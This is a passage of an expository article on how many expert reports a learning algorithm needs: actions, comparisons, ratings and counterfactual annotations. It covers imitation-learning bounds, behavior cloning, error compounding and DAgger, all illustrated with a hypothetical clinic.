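# How many expert reports a learner needs: sample complexity for actions, preferences, ratings and counterfactual annotations

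## What experts can report and how learning cost is counted

In machine learning, a program can learn to make decisions from what an expert, either a competent person or another program, shows or tells it. The best-known form is imitation learning, in which the learner copies recorded actions, but an expert can also compare two options, rate one, correct a mistake or estimate what an untaken action would have led to. Developers use experts when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to describe with a numerical reward. Because this help takes up the expert's time, researchers study how much of it a learner needs. A *report* is whatever the expert provides at one query. The *sample complexity* is the number of reports that is sufficient, or that every method needs, to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

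### One decision, then twenty

Suppose a clinic sees 100 equally common types of patient and has 10 treatments. The patient type is the *state*, the treatment is the *action*, and the benefit to the patient, a number between 0 and 1, is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every patient type. There are 10^100 policies that name a single treatment for each type. The set from which the learner chooses is the *policy class*, written Π, and |Π| is its size. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) calls a class that allows any action in any state the "trivial policy class". Despite the name, learning in this class is not easy, because nothing the learner finds out about one patient type helps with another. The problem would be far easier if the clinic knew that the right rule was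 one of 1,000 written protocols.

*Suboptimality* is the expected total reward of a comparison policy (the expert's or the best available) minus that of the learned policy. The clinic tolerates an average suboptimality of 0.05 per decision. A learner can reach that limit by treating every patient slightly wrong, or by treating 95 patient types perfectly and the other five as badly as possible.

In the long version, each patient needs 20 decisions in a row, and each treatment affects the patient's condition at the next decision. The number of decisions is the *horizon*, H. One run through all 20 is an episode, and a recorded episode of the expert at work is a *demonstration*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines the suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ against an expert π* as J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected sum of rewards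 over an episode under policy π. The clinic allows a total loss of 1, the same 0.05 per decision as before. The problem is still harder, because of error compounding, in which one wrong treatment can put the patient in a condition that the expert's patients never reached, and further mistakes may follow there.

### How to read a bound

In the usual formal definition, given by Li and colleagues, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the class. Its sample complexity is the number of observations it has made when it stops. For the clinic, ε is 0.05, and we can set the failure probability δ to 0.05 too.

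An upper bound is a guarantee for one algorithm on every problem in a given class. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a standard upper bound for behavior cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions. After n demonstrations, the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. In the one-decision clinic, ln |Π| is about 230 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so if the bound's constant is one, the bound falls to 0.05 at roughly 4,700 demonstrations. This figure is illustrative, since the true constant could be several times larger or smaller.

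The rate at which error shrinks matters more than the constant. Doubling the data halves an error that shrinks like 1/n, but it takes four times the data to halve one that shrinks like 1/√n. To continue the illustration, if the bound were the square root of log(|Π|/δ)/n, the same target would take about 93,000 demonstrations.

A lower bound means that for every algorithm there is some problem on which its suboptimality is at least that large. When the upper and lower bounds match, the best achievable suboptimality is known up to a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove matching bounds of order |S|H²/N for a finite set of states S, N recorded demonstrations and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. If the learner also knows exactly how each action changes the state, their algorithm's suboptimality is at most of order |S|H^1.5/N, while their lower bound is of order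 |S|H/N. These bounds differ by a factor of √H, about 4.5 for the clinic's 20 decisions, and the best achievable suboptimality could lie anywhere between them.

Bounds of this kind are usually *minimax* bounds, which describe the best accuracy that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. They are therefore pessimistic about any particular clinic. In the one-decision case, the error bound of Rajaraman and colleagues reduces to |S|/N. For illustration, 100 patient types and a tolerance of 0.05 would suggest 2,000 demonstrations. Because the patient types in the example are equally common, we can also calculate directly how likely a type is to be missed. The chance that a given type has not appeared among n random patients is 0.99^n, which drops below 0.05 at n = 299. The bound gives a larger figure because it must also cover clinics with many rare patient types, which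 take longer to learn.

### The kinds of report

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions, but the content of a single answer matters most when counting how many answers a learner needs.

The clinic's expert might name the best treatment for a patient, or instead give probabilities, such as 70% for treatment 4 and 30% for treatment 7. She might rate a treatment with a number, either for its immediate benefit or for its *long-run value*, the expected total reward if the patient gets that treatment now and later treatments follow a given policy. She might say which of two treatments is better. Given the file of a patient who received treatment 3, she might also estimate what treatment 7 would have done, which is a *counterfactual annotation*.

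She might also correct a choice the learner has made. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes a correction as referring directly to an observed instance, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as a change that improves an observed stretch of behaviour. The improved choice need not be the best one, so getting from the worst treatment to the best could take as many as nine successive corrections.

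Suppose that the expert never errs, that no two treatments tie, and that the learner may choose its questions. In the one-decision clinic, the learner can determine the whole policy from 100 best-action reports, one per patient type. With comparisons it needs 900, or nine per patient type, because every treatment except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. With single ratings it needs 1,000, because any unrated treatment could be the best. If the expert annotates each visit with the values of all ten treatments, 100 visits are enough. The tolerance of 0.05 lowers these numbers slightly. The learner can guess for five patient types, so it needs only 95 best-action reports or 855 comparisons.

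Ranking all the treatments takes more comparisons than finding the best one. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, state that standard sorting needs n log2 n comparisons to rank n objects. For ten treatments, that is about 33 comparisons, while finding the best one takes nine.

### The counting bound

There is a simple floor under all such numbers. Let each report have k possible answers, with no noise. After n reports the learner has seen one of at most k^n sequences of answers, and it turns each sequence into one policy. If it must be able to end at any of the |Π| policies, then k^n has to be at least |Π|, and therefore

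n ≥ log|Π| / log k.

Identifying one policy in Π takes log2|Π| bits, and a report with k possible answers carries at most log2 k bits. A learner that gets only yes/no answers therefore needs at least log2|Π| of them. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses this bound to judge whether a questioning procedure is near-optimal. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a randomized learner that succeeds with probability 3/4 can beat the deterministic bound by at most one yes/no question.

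The clinic's 10^100 policies amount to about 332 bits. The table sets the floor beside the noiseless counts, with values on a 100-point scale.

| Report | Possible answers | Floor from counting | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best treatment for a patient type | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Comparison of two treatments | 2 | 333 | 900 |
| Rating of one treatment | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Values of all ten treatments | 10^20 | 5 | 100 |

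Only the best-action report meets its floor, the minimum number of reports implied by how many bits each one can carry. A comparison could in principle halve the candidates, but comparing two of ten treatments rules out only one. Most of a rating's 6.6 bits describe how good a treatment is, while the learner only needs to know which treatment is best. An annotated visit can carry 66 bits, but they all concern one patient type, leaving the other 99 unknown.

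The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) constructs a problem with p possible labels in which identifying the hidden function takes about d log p bits (d is the dimension of the problem), but each reply reveals only about 1/p of a bit. The learner then needs on the order of d·p·log p queries. Counting possible answers therefore gives a valid lower bound on the number of queries, but it predicts the actual number poorly unless the questions split the remaining candidates evenly.

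In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sorts words into positive and negative, and prove a lower bound with log2 of the number of possible answers in the denominator. They then simulated annotators from crowdsourced word scores and let the learner choose the words. To reach 75% accuracy, the learner needed 1,310 plain labels. It needed 468 answers when the annotator also picked the most positive or most negative of four words, and 191 when the annotator ranked all four and marked where the positive ones ended. These are 2.8 and 6.9 times fewer answers than with plain labels. The richer answers can carry at most 3 and 6.9 bits, compared with one for a label, so the bit count predicted the savings rather well in this task.

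### What else moves the count

Even for the same kind of report, the number a learner needs depends on who picks the states. The clinic's learner needs 95 best-action reports when it can ask about any patient type, and about 300 when it has to take patients as they come. Foster and colleagues distinguish an offline learner, which receives a fixed set of the expert's episodes, from an interactive one, which acts for itself while the expert labels the states it reaches. The number of reports also depends on which questions the learner asks. Jamieson and Nowak show that if n objects lie in a d-dimensional space and are ranked by distance from a common reference point, slightly more than d log n well-chosen comparisons identify the ranking on average, whereas with randomly chosen comparisons almost every pair has to be compared.

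Noise greatly increases the number of observations a learner needs. An expert who finds two treatments nearly equal may answer differently on different days, and in the Bradley-Terry model the chance of each answer depends on the difference in reward. Outcomes vary too. When patients arrive at random and the learner sees only the noisy reward of the treatment it gives, Li and colleagues find that the minimax sample complexity of the trivial class is |A|(|C| + log(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for |A| actions and |C| patient types. With the constant set to one for illustration, the clinic needs about 412,000 observations, compared with 1,000 noiseless ratings. Most of the increase comes from the factor 1/ε², which is 400 here. Solving each patient type separately to full confidence would take about 1.2 million observations by the same calculation. Li and colleagues call it somewhat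 surprising that this natural strategy is not optimal. It needs more observations because it requires full confidence for each of the 100 patient types, while the clinic needs confidence only in the policy as a whole.

A problem is *realizable* if the learner's class contains the true policy or reward function. The clinic's class contains every rule, so its problem is realizable. It would not be if the learner's rules could use only the patient's age while the expert also looked at blood tests. The expert could then treat two patients of the same age differently, and no amount of data would let the learner match those decisions. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) gives a lower bound for classification when the problem may not be realizable. If even the best rule in the class may have an error rate of η, any interactive learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² queries to come within ε of that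 rate, where d measures the richness of the class. The 1/ε² factor remains even though the learner chooses its own questions.

The information a learner needs also depends on its goal. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, even a suboptimal one. If the clinic's expert loses 0.04 per decision against the best possible treatment, a learner that comes within 0.05 of her may be 0.09 short of the best, and demonstrations without rewards don't reveal this gap. Finding the best policy therefore requires some information about value. Recovering the reward itself requires more, which in the one-decision clinic means all 1,000 numbers. Noiseless comparisons can't determine these numbers, because any two sets of rewards with the same order produce the same answers.

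### Episodes, labels and minutes

A sample complexity of 1,000 is hard to interpret unless the unit being counted is stated. An episode in the long clinic contains 20 labelled states, and an annotated visit contains ten values. An episode of 20 decisions may be worth less than 20 separate patients because decisions within an episode depend on one another. Foster and colleagues point out that this dependence is why the standard bound on the cloning error does not improve with the length of the episode. They also note that the bound is tight even when the class contains only two policies.

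Whether interacting with the expert reduces the cost of learning can depend on the unit in which that cost is counted. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from the result that no interactive method improves on behavior cloning in general when one counts annotated episodes. They prove that an interactive method can outperform behavior cloning when one counts annotated states instead, if the expert recovers from mistakes at low cost. Labels given on request are also likely to cost more than labels from the expert's ordinary work, so Li and Zhang charge C units for each requested label, with C at least 1, and one unit for each ordinary label. Whether interaction is worthwhile then depends partly on C, which varies with the clinic's staff and can't be derived mathematically.

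The clinic pays for experts' time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people on the word task and found that a label took about 4.4 seconds, a pick from four took 6.5 and a ranking of four took 17.3. For the number of answers each method needed, the total was roughly 95 minutes for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings. Ranking needed by far the fewest answers but took slightly longer overall than picking.

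Other timings vary considerably with the task. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, and the comparison version was quicker than the scoring version in all seven. Comparisons took 84 seconds against 305 for distances between cities, and 31 against 70 for guessing ages from photographs. But these are times for a whole task, and the comparison version presented the questions in pairs. If ten photographs made five pairs, each comparison took about 6 seconds, only slightly less than the 7 seconds for each score. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found comparisons faster on average, but with only eight raters.

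The time an explanation takes also depends on the task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators took just under a minute to judge an item and about five times as long to talk through their reasons afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain preference between two long answers took 419 seconds, and a preference with the good and bad passages marked took 455. Marking the passages added little time because most of the time went to reading. It also produced about ten training pairs, compared with one from a plain preference, although most of the ten were synthetic.

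For the clinic, the time each report takes could matter as much as the number of reports. The counts for comparisons (900) and ratings (1,000) are close enough that whichever is quicker to give will take less time in total. Best-action reports have a larger advantage because only 100 are needed. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that picking one word from a list takes 4.01 seconds plus 0.63 seconds per word on the list, which gives 10.3 seconds for a list of ten and 5.3 for a list of two. If picking a treatment took as long as picking a word, 100 picks from ten would take 17 minutes and 900 picks from two would take 79. A doctor's time may well rise more steeply with the number of treatments, but a best-action report would have to take nine times as long as a comparison to lose its advantage.

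## Optimal actions in recorded demonstrations

The clinic already has expert reports, because its files record the treatment the expert gave each patient. Behavior cloning turns these files into an ordinary prediction problem, with the patient's type as the input and the expert's treatment as the output. If the expert always treats a given type in the same way and Π contains every possible rule, the learned policy is a lookup table that repeats the expert's treatment for every type in the files and guesses for the others.

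### The chance of an unseen patient

In the one-decision clinic, such a learner can lose reward only on patient types that are missing from the files. Suppose a type makes up a fraction p of all patients. The chance that n files contain no patient of that type is (1 − p)^n, and a wrong treatment costs at most 1, so the type adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected loss. This product is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is just under 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up over all the types gives

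expected loss ≤ |S|/(en).

For 100 types, the bound falls to 0.05 at n = 736, whereas 299 files are enough when all types are equally common. In the worst-case clinic, 99 types each appear about once in 737 patients, and all other patients are of one common type. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with the slightly looser constant 4/9 in place of 1/e, which would give n = 889.

These figures are averages over all the sets of files the clinic might have. With 299 files, about five types are missing on average, but six or more are missing in more than a third of cases. With about 360 files, the chance of missing six or more falls below 5%. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, when the proportions of patient types are unknown, the missing share exceeds its average by 3√|S| log(1/δ)/N or more with probability at most δ. Adding this margin at δ = 0.05 raises the requirement from 889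 files to about 2,700.

### How errors compound

In the long clinic, a wrong treatment also affects what happens next. Suppose the learner departs from the expert with probability ε at each decision, and that its first departure puts the patient in a condition from which it never earns anything again. The first departure comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). It costs at most H − t + 1, the full reward for that decision and all later ones. The expected loss is therefore at most

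ε·H + ε(1 − ε)·(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)·1 ≤ εH(H + 1)/2,

which is of order εH². With an error rate of 5%, the clinic could lose 7.8 of its 20 points. It would lose only 1 point if each error spoiled a single decision. To keep the loss down to 1 despite compounding, the learner needs an error rate of about 0.5%.

The same order holds without assuming that errors are independent. Imagine that the expert and the learner treat two copies of the same patient, and that chance events affect both copies alike. The copies stay in the same condition until the two choices first differ. If ε is the learner's average error rate on the expert's own patients, the chance that the choices ever differ during the episode is at most Hε. A difference reduces the total reward by at most H, so the expected loss is at most εH². Rajaraman and colleagues credit this bound, capped at H and written min{H, εH²},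 to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell.

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of εH². But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that a given error rate can cause a large loss, but it doesn't establish how many demonstrations a learner needs to avoid that loss.

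### A worst case for every learner

An upper bound on that number follows from the two arguments above. At each of the H decisions, the probability that a patient treated by the expert is in a condition the N demonstrations don't include at that decision is of order |S|/N. This is the learner's error rate, and multiplying it by H² gives an expected loss of order |S|H²/N. The number of treatments doesn't appear because one demonstration is enough to show which treatment the expert chooses, however many options there are. With the constant set to one for illustration, the long clinic would need 40,000 demonstrations.

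Rajaraman and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better in general by constructing a family of hard problems. One condition is a dead end that gives no reward and never changes. Of the others, one is common and the rest each occur with probability 1/(N + 1), the same least favourable frequency as in the one-decision proof. The expert's treatment is drawn at random for every condition and every decision, so seeing how she treats a condition at decision 3 doesn't help predict how she treats it at decision 4. If the learner gives her treatment, it receives a reward of 1 and the patient's next condition is a fresh draw, while any other treatment leads to the dead end.

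A rare condition is missing from the records for a given decision with probability about 1/e. The learner can then only guess, and with two or more treatments it guesses wrong at least half the time. So at every decision it falls into the dead end with probability of order |S|/N, and the sum from the previous subsection gives a loss of order |S|H²/N.

Asking the expert questions doesn't help in this family. If the learner treats patients itself and can ask the expert what she would do, any departure from her choices leads to the dead end, where it learns nothing useful for the rest of the episode. It learns most by following her at every decision, which produces the same records that behavior cloning starts from. The lower bound therefore also applies to interactive methods such as DAgger. Mistakes are rarely this permanent in real clinics, since many wrong treatments can be corrected at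 the next visit.

### When the learner knows what treatments do

The construction depends on the learner not knowing where each treatment leads. A learner that knows how treatments change a patient's condition can plan a way back to conditions that the records cover. Rajaraman and colleagues use this knowledge in their algorithm MIMIC-MD, which splits the demonstrations into two halves. The learner copies the expert in every condition that appears in the first half. It then takes the episodes in the second half that include a condition absent from the first, and records how often each combination of condition and treatment occurs in them. Because it knows the effects of treatments, it can compute the same frequencies for any policy, and it chooses the policy whose frequencies are closest to the recorded ones.

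Maximum likelihood can't settle this choice, because every policy that copies the recorded actions gives the records the same probability, whatever it does elsewhere. The matching also preserves the fast 1/N rate, since it concerns only the small share of episodes, of order |S|H/N, that contain an unfamiliar condition.

The resulting loss is of order |S|H^1.5/N, so the clinic needs about 8,900 demonstrations with the constant set to one. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove that the exponent 1.5 can't be improved when there are three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time. Their lower bound, H^1.5/N, doesn't include the number of states, so for the clinic's 100 conditions the earlier lower bound of |S|H/N is still stronger (2,000/N against 89/N). This leaves a range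 of about 2,000 to 8,900 demonstrations.

They also find that knowing the expert is optimal helps if the learner knows the transitions. In three-state problems with a reward only at the end, an algorithm that uses this fact has a loss of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, however long the episode. Without it, the loss must grow at least like √H/N. When the transitions are unknown, the assumption gives no advantage in the worst case, because the expert in the dead-end construction already earns the highest possible reward.

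The 2021 paper also compares demonstrations with trial and error, where the learner sees rewards but has no expert. The best possible loss for trial and error is of order √(H³|S||A|/N). With constants again set to one, the clinic would need 8 million episodes, compared with 40,000 expert episodes under the pessimistic quadratic bound.

### One rule for all twenty decisions

The quadratic bound holds even if the expert follows a different rule at each decision, but many experts use the same rule throughout. If the clinic's expert treats a condition the same way whenever she sees it, a record from decision 3 is just as useful at decision 17, and a short counting argument removes one factor of H from the bound.

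Among N + 1 episodes of the expert's work, call an episode novel if it contains a condition that none of the others contains. Each condition can make at most one episode novel, so at most |S| episodes are novel. The episodes are interchangeable, so the last one is novel with probability at most |S|/(N + 1). If it isn't novel, a learner that has copied the first N agrees with the expert at every decision. The expected loss is therefore at most H|S|/(N + 1), and the long clinic needs about 2,000 demonstrations. If the rule may change at every decision, the same argument applies to 2,000 pairs of condition and decision instead of 100 conditions, and the number of demonstrations needed returns to 40,000.

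Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any finite policy class, including policies that generalise from familiar patients to new ones. Their learner minimises the *log loss*, the sum over all recorded decisions of log(1/π(a|x)), where π(a|x) is the probability that policy π gives to the recorded action a in state x. This is the same as choosing the policy under which the records are most probable. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

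J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon affects the bound only through R and the size of the class. If the 20 decisions share one rule, R is 20 and the clinic's class has 10^100 members, so log|Π| is about 230. With the constant set to one and δ left out, the bound gives 20 × 230, or about 4,600 demonstrations. The older analysis multiplied log|Π| by H², which gives about 92,000. If every decision can have its own rule, log|Π| is 20 times larger and the new bound also gives 92,000. With the proven constant of 8 and δ = 0.05, the shared-rule figure is about 37,400, so 4,600 is useful for comparing bounds but is not a guarantee.

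The proof measures how much the learner's episodes differ from the expert's by the *Hellinger distance*. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible episodes z, its square is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))².

D² is 0 when the distributions are the same and 2 when they have no episode in common. By a standard result about maximum likelihood, D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n after n demonstrations. Foster and colleagues relate this to reward through the probability ρ that the learner and the expert choose differently at least once in an episode. The learner loses no reward in an episode without a difference and at most R in any other, so the loss is at most Rρ.

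Up to the first difference, both policies have seen the same states and taken the same actions, so ρ is the same whether the learner or the expert is treating the patient. This avoids the compounding, because the proof never has to consider what the learner does in unfamiliar states. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D², and the bound follows. The older argument multiplied the estimated error at one decision by H to cover the episode, which overstates the risk if a learner's errors tend to fall in the same few episodes.

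No algorithm can guarantee a loss below order H/n for every policy class. Foster and colleagues give a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner loses at least that much, even if it can query the expert.

If the class contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's, a learner that minimises the number of wrong predictions gets the same rate as one that minimises log loss. Log loss helps when the fit is imperfect, because an optimisation error can be multiplied by RH when it is measured in wrong predictions, but only by R when it is measured in log loss.

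### Testing the horizon in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained neural networks on tasks such as Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and the Atari game Beamrider, in which a player shoots at enemies. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every length. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss in Walker2d stayed roughly the same as episodes grew longer. In Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because a longer episode contains more examples.

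In two other tasks, however, losses grew with the length of the task. The trend appeared when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and it was milder in a simple driving task. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the policy class, since a longer bracket problem needs a more complicated expert, which increases log|Π|. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, rose with the length of the bracket sequence and rose much less in the driving task. This is consistent with their explanation, but the measure is only a proxy for log|Π|, the quantity in the bound.

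The experiments also tested the theory under favorable conditions. The learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's, which guaranteed that the policy class contained the expert's policy. Nobody can guarantee this with a human expert. The flat curves are evidence that long episodes need not hurt behavior cloning, but they provide little evidence that log loss in particular has an advantage, because squared-error loss did about as well in Walker2d and in the driving task.

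### Experts who vary their choices

All the fast rates so far depend on an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose instead that she chooses at random between treatments 4 and 7, and that 4 is better. The learner must now estimate how often she picks each, but a file shows only the treatment she gave. Frequencies are much harder to learn than fixed choices. If she always gives treatment 4 and the learner gives it 90% of the time, the squared Hellinger distance between them is about 0.10. If she gives it 50% of the time and the learner 60%, the squared distance is about 0.01. The number of observations needed to detect a difference is of order one over the squared distance, so the same ten-point gap takes about ten times as much data to detect in the second case.

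For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound whose leading term is

√(σ² log|Π|/n).

Here σ² is the variance in long-run value caused by the expert's random choices, summed over the episode, and it is at most R². The learner therefore needs on the order of σ² log|Π|/ε² demonstrations to reach a loss of ε. In the clinic, with σ² at its maximum of 400, a policy class of the same size as before and a constant of one, this is again about 92,000. If no single choice changes a patient's expected total by more than 1, σ² is at most 20 and the leading term falls back to about 4,600, though it still grows like 1/ε². A matching lower bound shows that some problems require this rate, even for learners that can query the expert.

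This result is consistent with an earlier theorem that seems to contradict it. In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a learner that copies the expert's observed frequencies has an expected loss of order |S|H² log(N)/N, even if the expert chooses at random. Both results are correct because the theorem bounds only the loss averaged over samples. Suppose treatment 4 is worth 1, treatment 7 is worth 0, and the expert picks each half the time. After 100 patients, the learner might have seen treatment 4 in 44 files or in 56. If it copies what it saw, it does worse than the expert in the first case and better in the second. Over all samples these gains and losses cancel, so its expected value equals the expert's. But in about 14% of samples it falls more than 0.05 short of her, and the typical deviation in any one sample shrinks only like 1/√n.

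The proof of the 2020 theorem uses this cancellation. It replaces the learner with one that repeats the first recorded action for each condition and decision, and the two have the same expected value. On average, this substitute differs from the expert only if it meets a condition missing from the records. Foster and colleagues note that the argument needs an unbiased estimate of the expert's policy, which is available when states and actions are few, and they doubt that the fast average rate extends to general policy classes. A clinic training one policy from one set of files should plan for the slower rate, because the fast rate is an average over all the sets it might have drawn.

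### Questions with many correct answers

An expert's random choices add little to the number of demonstrations needed if the alternatives are equally good, because σ² is then zero. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who can choose among many correct answers, as with a mathematics problem that may have millions of correct solutions differing only in wording. If the expert is optimal and her policy belongs to a known class Π, maximum likelihood needs on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, even if she varies her answers. But Π then has to describe her habits, including which solutions she tends to write, and it would be simpler to describe what makes a solution correct.

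Joshi and colleagues therefore assume only that the true reward function is one of M known candidates, and place no limits on how the expert chooses among correct answers. They show that likelihood maximization can fail under this assumption with just two candidates. Suppose only answer 0 is ever correct under the first candidate, while both 0 and 1 are always correct under the second. If the first candidate is the true one, every demonstration shows 0, which is also consistent with the second. A policy that answers 0 to the questions it has seen and 1 to all others fits the data perfectly but is wrong on every new question.

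A second theorem shows that the problem remains even if each candidate is allowed only one policy, which picks evenly among the answers that the candidate accepts. Suppose that six of the clinic's ten treatments (1, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10) are correct for one patient type, and that the expert always gives treatment 1. A rival candidate accepts treatments 1 to 5. The true candidate's policy gives treatment 1 with probability 1/6, and the rival's policy gives it with probability 1/5. The rival's policy therefore has the higher likelihood however many files the clinic collects, but it treats only one patient in five correctly.

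The algorithm that Joshi and colleagues propose starts by giving every candidate a weight of 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that accept each possible answer and gives the answer with the largest total. It then sees the expert's answer but never finds out whether its own was correct. The algorithm removes every candidate that rejects the expert's answer and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's answer.

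This works because the total weight can't increase. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the candidates that accept only the expert's answer weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's. Doubling the weight of the first group and removing the second therefore can't raise the total. The true candidate is never removed, and its weight doubles every time the learner is wrong. After k mistakes its weight is 2^k, which can't exceed the initial total of M, so the learner makes at most log2 M mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, that is at most nine mistakes over any number of questions.

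For questions drawn at random, the algorithm needs on the order of (log M)/ε demonstrations from an optimal expert. With 1,000 candidate lists of acceptable treatments, the clinic would need about 140 demonstrations if the constant is set to one, or about 3,100 with the proven constants and δ = 0.05. Neither figure depends on how many treatments exist or how many are acceptable. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the number needed rises towards (log M)/ε², a rate Syed and Schapire had already reached in 2007 with a similar method.

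The obstacle is computation, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate. If the reward function is a neural network, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The result proves that the demonstrations contain enough information, but it does not yet provide a practical way to extract it with a large model.

### Doses instead of treatments

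So far, the expert at the clinic has chosen from ten treatments. Often the expert also chooses a dose from a continuous range, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. Counting disagreements is useless here, since 9.9 mg instead of 10 mg would count as an error. A common solution, called action quantization, is to round each dose to one of a limited number of values and clone the rounded doses. Robotics developers use it to apply language-model architectures to continuous movements.

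Rounding introduces an error that more data can't remove. The files show how patients responded to the doses they received, but the learner will give rounded doses. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study when these small differences stay small over a long episode. They prove that, under two conditions, cloning rounded actions with log loss keeps the best possible sample complexity, and the error from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon.

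The first is stability, meaning that a small change in the dose has a limited effect on the patient's later condition. In the most favourable version, the effect fades by a constant factor at each step. If it halves each time, and a rounding error of size r initially shifts the patient's condition by at most r, the accumulated shift stays below r + r/2 + r/4 + …, or 2r, even after hundreds of decisions. The second is smoothness, meaning that patients in similar conditions must have similar probabilities of receiving each rounded dose. Otherwise, a tiny shift in the patient's condition could cause a large change in treatment. Cao and Xie show that the error can still grow exponentially with the horizon if the expert and the learner both have only the weaker property that the dose itself varies gradually with the patient's condition.

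Rounding to fixed, evenly spaced doses works fairly well. Rounding learned from the expert's data can have a smaller average error on those data but still break the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses once the learner is treating patients. Cao and Xie also propose adding a model of how actions change the state. With this model, the guarantee no longer requires smoothness, and the loss from rounding grows more slowly with the horizon.

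## Expert actions at the states the learner reaches

A cloned policy's mistakes can take patients into conditions that the expert's files don't cover. Interactive learning fills this gap by having the expert report what she would have done in the conditions the learner's own patients reach. She still names one treatment per report, but the learner's behaviour now determines which conditions she labels.

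### How DAgger works

The standard interactive method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a policy on episodes in which the expert acted.
2. Let this policy treat new patients, and record every condition they reach.
3. Ask the expert which treatment she would give in each of those conditions.
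4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. The first few policies make many mistakes and may reach states that a better policy would never reach, so the expert can make some of the decisions in early rounds. Ross and colleagues found that letting the learner make all the decisions after the first round often worked best.

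The expert's answers are added to the data but don't change what happens to the patient, so real patients would suffer from the learner's mistakes during training. The sample complexity doesn't include this harm. Li and Zhang, for example, assume that running the learner's policy has no downside.

### The performance difference lemma

DAgger's guarantee starts from an exact formula for the learner's loss. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected reward from decision h onwards if a patient in state s gets treatment a and the expert makes all later decisions. The performance difference lemma is

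J(π*) − J(π) = Σ E[Q_h(s_h, π*(s_h)) − Q_h(s_h, π(s_h))],

where the sum runs over the H decisions and s_h is the state that the learner's patients have reached at decision h.

To prove it, we let the learner make the first k decisions of an episode and the expert make the rest. With k = 0 the expected reward is J(π*), and with k = 20 it is J(π). Raising k by one changes who makes a single decision, with the learner treating the patient before it and the expert afterwards, so the expected reward falls by exactly one term of the sum. Adding these terms over all 20 steps gives J(π*) − J(π).

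A term is zero when the learner and the expert choose the same treatment. When they differ, it is at most μ, the *recoverability* parameter, which is the largest loss from one wrong treatment if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the decisions on its own patients, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μHε.

In the older bound for cloning, εH², ε is the error rate on the expert's patients. Here it is the error rate on the learner's patients, which DAgger's labels measure directly.

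Suppose the clinic treats high blood pressure, and a wrong drug wastes one visit but does no lasting harm. Then μ is 1, and an error rate of 5% loses at most 1 of the 20 points, which is the most the clinic tolerates. Now suppose a wrong drug destroys the patient's kidneys, and no later visit brings any benefit. A mistake at the first decision loses all 20 points, so μ is 20 and the bound requires an error rate of at most 0.25%. Later mistakes lose fewer points, so a more careful sum allows about 0.5%. This is the same rate as for cloning, because the expert's advice can't help a patient whose kidneys have already failed.

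### From labels to an error rate

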